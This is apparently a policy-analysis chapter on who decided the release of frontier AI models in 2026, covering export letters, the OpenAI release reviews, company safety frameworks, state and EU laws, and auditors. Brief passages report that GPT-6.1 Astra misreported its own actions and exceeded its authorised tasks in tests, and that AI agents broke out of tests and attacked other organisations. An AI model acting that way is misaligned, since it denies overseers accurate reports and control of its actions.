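The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main law under which the Commerce Department controls exports of civilian products and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. The bureau normally changes these regulations publicly and lets companies comment. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, in which it privately notifies a single company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement applies immediately.

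BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that BIS applied a familiar tool with unprecedented breadth, since a letter about chips usually names specific buyers and this one covered every foreigner in the world.

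Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence users from a fixed set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, which is an odd basis for an order that also applied to Canadians. The other is a section of the 2018 Act that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power.

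Even if both provisions apply, they only cover exports, and it is unclear whether letting foreigners use a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" doctrine, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If Fable 5's weights are controlled, giving a French engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office access to them probably qualifies. But almost all of Anthropic's customers use the model without access to its weights. When a nurse in Lyon asks Fable 5 to tidy up a spreadsheet, her question goes to a server, the answer comes back, and she never receives the weights.

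Rozenshtein (2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*) finds it plausible that the government had the authority. He thinks the weights fit the regulations most clearly, but a control on weights alone would have applied only to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the flaw. He suggests the government could try to cover other foreign users by arguing that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which can include software for cyberattacks, so a detailed answer about how to build such software might count. This argument would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those answers, which was the point in dispute.

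The Harvard essay argues the opposite, that the order probably exceeded the department's authority. Its argument depends on the meaning of "release", because a deemed export requires one. In 2016 BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one. BIS has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and a Fable 5 user, like a cloud customer, never sees the underlying technology.

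The government's best reply may be distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If answers can carry a model's abilities abroad, access to the model begins to look like a transfer. But the essay draws a close parallel with ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes recover the source code, which people write and read, from a finished program, yet the rule on deemed exports covers source code but not the finished program. If that possibility doesn't make a program controlled technology, it is hard to see why distillation should do so for a chatbot's answers.

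Both sides accept that weights could be controlled, and Rozenshtein agrees it is far from clear that remote use is an export. He notes that the House passed a bill in January 2026, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill suggests that many legislators thought the government lacked this power, though legislators sometimes spell out powers that an agency already has. The two sides still disagree over Rozenshtein's theory about answers. The letter's wording supports the Harvard essay on this point, because Lutnick required a licence for the two models but did not mention their answers or identify any controlled item that the answers might help someone build.

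Other laws would not have worked much better. The Biden administration wrote a rule putting model weights on the list of controlled items, but Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The Treasury's sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the statute behind them protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The company Legion Legaltech raised that protection when it sued the government over the order on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide.

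### Congress asks for the legal basis

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick asking for his legal authority, the technical evaluations behind the decision, the review process and the criteria for restoring access (Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other companies' models could face the same restrictions, and requested an answer by 26 June.

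Kessler testified in July that no other department had reviewed the order and that none had to. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application, but BIS can send an "is informed" letter without them. A request to sell one product to one foreign buyer can therefore receive more scrutiny inside the government than the decision to restrict that product worldwide.

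When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was CAISI's job. He did not describe what CAISI had found. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of writing rules for all of them. Kessler said he did not believe that more regulation "equates to more national security".

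If a released model could help people attack hospitals or power grids, several months of public comment would take far too long. But the need for speed doesn't explain why officials kept their reasons secret after the models were offline, when they had more than two weeks to publish them.

### GPT-5.6 and "the government picking the customers"

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government has asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer".

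The preview began on 26 June with about 20 organisations, whose names OpenAI did not publish. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI sent customers' names to the government and officials gave feedback. Nobody published criteria, and customers whom officials rejected had no way to appeal.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, was not dangerous enough to need this by OpenAI's own standards. The company's safety framework has a "Critical" level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in tests on two web browsers, but did not assemble a working attack by itself. OpenAI conceded that such tests can't capture every way people might use a model, and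 gave this as one reason for a phased release.

Altman accepted the request but disliked the method. In a post on X quoted by CNA, he wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." The request combined testing a model and asking for stronger safeguards, which are ways of judging the product, with approving each customer. That approval power also lets a government decide which businesses get a new tool before their competitors, and it can do so for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI added that government access reviews should not become the "long-term default", because they keep the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

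OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the general public on 9 July, after receiving what it called a green light. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but he didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). It is therefore impossible to tell whether the 13-day delay made the model safer. Altman expected the next review to go more smoothly because both sides now knew the process.

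OpenAI described its restraint as voluntary, and legally it was. But the White House made its request while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, so OpenAI had a recent example of what might happen if it refused. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI and later criticized its decisions, calls the result an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

### OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

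OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra for extra safety testing when it first suspected that the model reached the company's Critical level. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which meant that its own framework required stronger safeguards before release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards were meant to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

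Two days later OpenAI released Astra in stages. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme came first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It therefore decided separately who could have the model and which abilities they could use. A company can do this when it runs its model on its own servers, while the export letter of 12 June treated each model as a single item.

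Astra was more dangerous than GPT-5.6 by OpenAI's measure, yet the government restricted GPT-5.6, the earlier model, more tightly. Timing may partly explain this. The administration was still building its testing framework in June, whereas Altman said OpenAI submitted Astra under the finished one. Astra also had heavier safeguards. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to argue that the government's intervention in June matched the level of danger.

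On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a more autonomous successor that it had planned to launch in October. In some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these two areas, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Rai does not mention any government request to shelve the model.

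The shelving is good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back a valuable product because of its own test results, even just before a major customer conference. It is weaker evidence that developers can be left to make such decisions alone. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and it could lower the standard at any time without outside approval. The faults it found also differ from the government's concern in June, which was hacking ability. A model that misreports its own actions could easily pass a hacking test.

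### Limits on military use

A developer can also release a model but forbid certain uses of it. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using the company's technology.

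Both positions have some force. An elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, and military planners can't easily rely on a tool whose supplier may object to a mission. But a supplier can normally set its terms of sale, and a buyer that dislikes them can go elsewhere. Anthropic's developers also know where its models fail, which matters a good deal if the proposed use is a weapon that fires by itself. The designation went beyond ending a contract by penalising Anthropic in its dealings with other companies. Rozenshtein considers the export order at least legally plausible but calls the designation legally dubious. Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court in mid-June.

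Anthropic's refusal gave it control over only its own models. The Pentagon could still seek the same uses from another developer, so the dispute had more effect on which company would supply the military than on what the military could do with AI.

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon also affected how people saw the export order. After the June shutdown, the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote in celebration that events were proving the Pentagon right to have expelled Anthropic "forever". This led some observers to see the order as further punishment. The request to OpenAI two weeks later counts against that reading, because OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration. Still, the two companies were hardly treated equally, since OpenAI received a request before its launch and Anthropic received a threat of prosecution after its own.

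### China's filing system

The Chinese state has decided whether public generative AI services can be released since it first regulated them. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise the public must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures do not cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

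Under this system, the company does the assessment and the state makes the final decision, much as in the hypothetical Larch case. The assessment has a wider purpose than the American reviews of 2026, because the measures also regulate political content and require services to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese developer therefore faces a more intrusive state than Anthropic or OpenAI does, but it knows before launch that it will have to file, whereas Anthropic learned three days after its models went on sale that it needed a licence.

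### How far the decision moved

The US government controlled the release decision for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, and by September OpenAI was again setting the limits on its own models.

| Model | Who set the limit | Means | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Export licence requirement | 12–30 June |
| Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Export licence requirement, with an approved list from 26 June | 12–30 June |
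| GPT-5.6 | White House offices, with OpenAI's consent | Request | 26 June–9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Its own safety framework | Staged from 3 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Its own release standards | Shelved on 28 September |

The export order was a takeover because Lutnick decided who could use two commercial models and backed his decision with the threat of prosecution. GPT-5.6 is less clearly a takeover, because OpenAI could legally have refused. The government did not accept responsibility in either case for what the models might do after it cleared them.

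Technical capacity explains little about how the takeover began. The government reportedly approved Fable 5 on 9 June and restricted it on 12 June. Between those dates it received a report from a private company, but it did not hire new testers. As the previous section noted, Transformer found little sign that CAISI's own tests influenced the order. Lutnick did, however, have a legal tool that took effect immediately and needed no other department's agreement, even if its use was open to challenge.

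The government's capacity probably mattered more to how the takeover ended. CAISI could examine the new safeguards. Without its own testers, the government would have had to trust Anthropic's assurances or keep the model offline. The government still depended on Anthropic to build the fix. With more capacity, it might have checked Amazon's finding against other models before acting, as Anthropic did afterwards, and asked for a better classifier without a worldwide shutdown.

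Anthropic did not object to the principle of a government veto. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found that it posed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. The order came with no published assessment and no such protections. Lutnick can still reimpose it. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to use if they avoid the voluntary testing framework.

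## Company safety policies and the laws built on them

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it judged the model by a standard it had written itself. Most frontier developers now publish such a standard, called a safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published an early and influential one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require similar frameworks by law, while Anthropic has withdrawn the strictest promise from its policy.

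### How a safety framework works

The original policy consisted of "if-then" commitments, as Anthropic (2026) explains. If a model could do certain dangerous things, the company had to protect it with stricter safeguards. A capability threshold is the point at which the stricter safeguards apply, such as when a model can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon.

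Anthropic sorted the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under ASL-3, which it activated for some models in May 2025, classifiers block dangerous requests and stronger security protects the weights from theft. It left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards such capable models would need.

Until February 2026, Anthropic also promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. If a model had become too capable for the existing safeguards, the company would have had to pause until it had strengthened them.

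Anthropic also judged its own compliance with its safety policy. In October 2024, it reported several lapses in the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. In one area, the tests weren't designed to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic concluded that the risk was minimal. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement.

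Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the lapses, since outsiders would probably never have learned of a three-day delay. But it also decided how serious the lapses were, and it responded to some of them by relaxing the rule. It narrowed another rule in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, so that its security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, which a jailbreak makes easier than stealing the model does. That may well be right, but Anthropic could change the rule without approval from anyone outside the company.

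OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and in May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The promise to pause had become an industry pledge, with no penalty for breaking it.

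By the time the companies met at the Paris summit in February 2025, governments had become less interested in holding them to their safety commitments. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes a summit devoted largely to economic opportunity, where US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety".

### What Anthropic dropped in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

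| Ability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same case for well-resourced attackers |
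| Sabotage by an AI system with access to sensitive assets | Publish its assessment of the risk | Make a strong case that the system will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating the work of top research teams | Log and analyse all critical AI development, and pursue ambitious security research | Make a strong case that neither hostile states nor the developer's own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe |

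Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage but does not guarantee that it will. It does not commit to meeting the recommendations in every case, and it no longer promises to pause if it falls short.

An appendix sets out two situations in which Anthropic will still delay a model. Both concern "highly capable" models, which it defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It may resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

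Suppose, however, that Anthropic and two rivals are all close to finishing highly capable models, and one rival is careless. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no significant lead and not every competitor has contained the risk. Anthropic uses this same situation to justify the change. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research.

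The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the company's assessment of a model's risks is adequate. If their decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors.

Anthropic has replaced its old promise with a roadmap of safety goals and a risk report published every three to six months. It grades its own progress on the goals, which it describes as public but not "hard commitments".

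### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' reply

Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite besides its competitors' behaviour. Its thresholds turned out to be hard to apply, because its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Those tests can therefore no longer show that a model is safe, but passing them doesn't show that it is dangerous either. Longer laboratory studies have also given ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

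The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would lead governments to act, but it found that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Kraus's account of the Paris summit supports the company's description of this shift.

Some safeguards may be beyond any single company. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, describes a security level called SL5 that would stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND considers it "currently not possible" and expects reaching it to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says that defining its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them would have defeated their purpose.

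For the recommendations as a whole, Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. These third parties would have the final say on who must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough, a function Anthropic has so far performed alone. If this takes the form of national regulation, Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules.

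In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI called its first reaction to the new version "rather negative", though it stressed that Anthropic was not lowering any existing safeguard. A commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, is sharper, arguing that the old policy read as an unconditional promise. The commenter calls the change "massive" because Anthropic could have written down that it would pause only if others did the same, if it had always meant that.

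The commenter is right about the size of the change. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would do the company the most harm, and for Anthropic that would be in a close race against careless rivals. Anthropic's argument about competition may still be correct, but the company could have made the same argument in 2023, when it promised to pause. Between then and the change, it mainly learned that governments were slower to act than it had hoped.

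In version 3.1 of the policy, published in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July, still included the appendix on competitors. OpenAI used a similar freedom when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company that is free to pause and has not committed to pausing can reverse its decision without breaking a commitment.

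### Enforced self-regulation

A government that wants to prevent this can make the company's own policy binding. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite called this approach "enforced self-regulation" in their 1992 book on business regulation, *Responsive Regulation*. Each firm writes its own rules, and a public regulator approves them or sends them back if they are too weak. The firm's compliance staff do most of the checking, the regulator checks the compliance staff, and the state can punish the firm for breaking its own rules.

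The method suits an industry that changes quickly and whose companies know more than their regulator. A developer can rewrite a test in a week, whereas a legislature may take a year. The rules can also fit each company's models. The obvious weakness is that firms may write rules they can easily keep. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed requiring public approval of the rules, which only works if the regulator understands the subject well enough to recognise a weak one.

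### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the act covers frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

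These large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of its abilities, its limits and the results of their safety assessments. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

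SB 53 mainly changed the third part of allocation, legal responsibility. Developers still write the standard and decide whether their models meet it, but they can now face a penalty for ignoring or lying about it. The law omits the approval step that Ayres and Braithwaite thought necessary. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains any material change.

SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law did not prevent this. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for legal requirements, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Other developers have a reason to copy this arrangement, because their lawyers will want any promise that carries a penalty to be short. The more ambitious promises may then move to documents that no court will enforce.

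The law is weakest on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Even Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, said that it "does a little, not enough".

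In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to putting California's SB 53 into practice. The guide treats the law chiefly as a way to produce evidence. Legislating early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm, so the law makes companies disclose what they know in the meantime. The guide finds that a year after the law passed, California still had basic choices to make, including which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. It also concludes that the state needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, and better information about serious incidents.

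The guide's list of contributors shows how few such people there are. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen moved into government, at the Office of Emergency Services.

### New York's RAISE Act

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), two states, New York and Illinois, have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, which are also based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

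New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under it, too, large developers will write and publish their own safety protocols. Hochul's office announced at the signing that the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

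The main difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large frontier developers. This brings New York a step closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's model, because state employees will be responsible for reading the protocols critically, though the office must first find people qualified to do so.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU gives the state a larger role. The AI Act itself sets duties for developers of the riskiest general-purpose models, including testing them for weaknesses, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and protecting the models from theft. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers received extra time to comply for models already on the market.

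The Code of Practice fills in the details of the act. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), independent experts wrote it after consulting companies and others, and the EU published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it obeys the act. One that refuses must still obey the act and prove it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed.

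Under the safety chapter, each company writes its own framework and gives the AI Office a copy. The office can demand more documents, evaluate the model itself and, if it finds a serious risk, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. At least formally, a public body therefore makes the final decision on whether a framework is adequate.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
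| Who writes the standard | Each large developer | Each large developer | Legislators set the duties, independent experts wrote the code, and each developer writes a framework |
| Who checks | Attorney general, relying largely on reports and tips | Office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | EU AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of annual sales |

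A developer with annual sales of $20 billion could face a European fine of up to $600 million. California would have to prove 600 violations to fine it the same amount (our calculation).

### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

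Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One set went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the office's informal talks on compliance. A company that receives a request has not been accused of anything, but it can be fined for a misleading answer.

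In October the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. Some argue that it does not, because it covers only models already on the market and the agents were still being tested. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, replied that the act does not apply during testing but applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

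This dispute affects more than the two companies. If the lawyers are right, the EU has no authority over the period when a developer first discovers what a model can do, and only the developer's own framework applies. The official's position is also awkward, because it would make a reckless test lawful until it went wrong.

The Commission may open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Newsit adds that a formal case could increase tension with Washington, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

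### Which American government makes the rules

In the United States, the states and the federal government are fighting over who may regulate developers. Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, a power called preemption. The technology industry has wanted preemption for years, arguing that one national set of rules is easier to follow than fifty state ones.

Congress first considered banning state AI laws with almost nothing to replace them, but the Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium 99 to 1 in July 2025. In December, Trump tried to discourage state laws without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365. The order cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

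The pressure had some effect. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senators that it was "categorically opposed" to Republican Doug Fiefia's bill, which resembled SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. In May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's broader AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC disputes that the president or any federal agency has the authority to override state law. No court had settled the question by the end of November.

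The White House's proposal to Congress, published on 20 March 2026, would override burdensome state laws without creating a new federal AI regulator. It relies on existing agencies and "industry-led standards" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Government would come close to withdrawing from frontier safety, since the states would lose their powers and no federal body would clearly gain them.

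Later bills in the House offered more in exchange for limiting state regulation. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, but also required large developers to publish safety plans and submit to outside audits. CAISI would have overseen the scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day, far more than California's.

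In July, the two sponsors moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Developers would still write their own plans for managing severe risks, but the federal government would enforce the rules instead of the states.

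Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November, and on the 19th Trahan proposed that the bill override only weaker state laws, which would make it a minimum standard. Obernolte had not agreed by the end of the month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Both sides of a debate in Washington on 1 December saw a federal role in frontier safety. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia wanted states to keep control of issues such as fraud and children's safety, but thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, said he wanted a consistent national approach and did not seek preemption "for its own sake".

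Their remaining disagreement is mostly about timing. A model released in California is available in Ohio the same day, which is a good argument for a national rule. But until Congress passes one, removing the state laws would leave only developers' voluntary policies in place. Fiefia also objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A national minimum standard would address that objection, but companies would still face the differing state rules that Schruers wants to avoid, and someone would have to decide which state laws count as stronger.

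### Developers ask for a slower pace

In September 2026 some of the leading developers asked for more regulation than the US government was offering. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters. Three days later, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

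Amodei's request follows from the reasoning behind version 3.0. A company that believes it cannot safely slow down alone has good reason to want a rule that slows everyone. Competitors who privately agree on a pace may break competition law, which is another reason to involve the government.

Critics suspect a different motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was exaggerating the danger to obtain rules that would hurt its rivals. Large companies can usually absorb the cost of regulation more easily than small ones. Kraus recalls that Cédric O, a former French minister and co-founder of the developer Mistral, warned in 2023 that high compliance costs under the AI Act "could kill Mistral".

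The laws passed so far give only limited support to the suspicion that they favor large technology companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic asks regulators in its own policy to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Anthropic supported SB 53, but several trade groups opposed it or demanded amendments, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. These groups represent many large technology companies, and they probably would not have fought a law that favored those companies.

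Exempting small companies does not resolve the issue for pacing, however, because a slowdown affects the companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Slowing every developer by the same proportion would preserve the leader's advantage, while stopping every developer at the same level of danger would let the others catch up. A company that wanted safety more than advantage should be willing to accept the second kind of limit.

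The White House refused any slowdown in AI development. By mid-September Trump had rejected guardrails for AI, according to Axios. Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. On 29 September he signed the voluntary accord under which the companies would police themselves.

California may try to do some of this alone. On 18 November Newsom published recommendations from a group of advisers that included Rob Reich, formerly of the US AI Safety Institute. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards and could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

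These powers would go well beyond enforced self-regulation, and the legislature has not yet granted them. They might also depend on what Congress decides. The June draft's freeze on state rules about how developers build models would probably have blocked a cap on self-improvement, while Trahan's minimum standard would let California keep one.

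## Outside auditors for AI developers

State laws are beginning to require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but state agencies employ few people who could tell whether a developer is following its framework. Private firms could check instead, much as accountants check a company's books, while the state decides which firms are good enough. In 2026, Illinois made audits compulsory from 2028, California began setting up a way to approve auditors, and six companies promised the White House to hire auditors.

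### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a broader system in their 2023 paper *Regulatory Markets*. A government would license several private regulators in each field. Every company would have to choose one, but could compare their costs and methods and switch to a better one. The private regulators would write requirements, monitor companies and penalise those that fell short. Hadfield and Clark also expected the regulators to invent new tools, some of them using AI.

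These bodies would set and enforce standards as well as audit. Competition should push them to keep costs down and try new methods. It could also make them lenient, because their customers would be the companies they regulate, including Clark's own employer.

### Ball's proposal

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adapts this idea to frontier developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would receive protection from certain lawsuits. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which later sponsored a California bill on the subject, and he now works at OpenAI.

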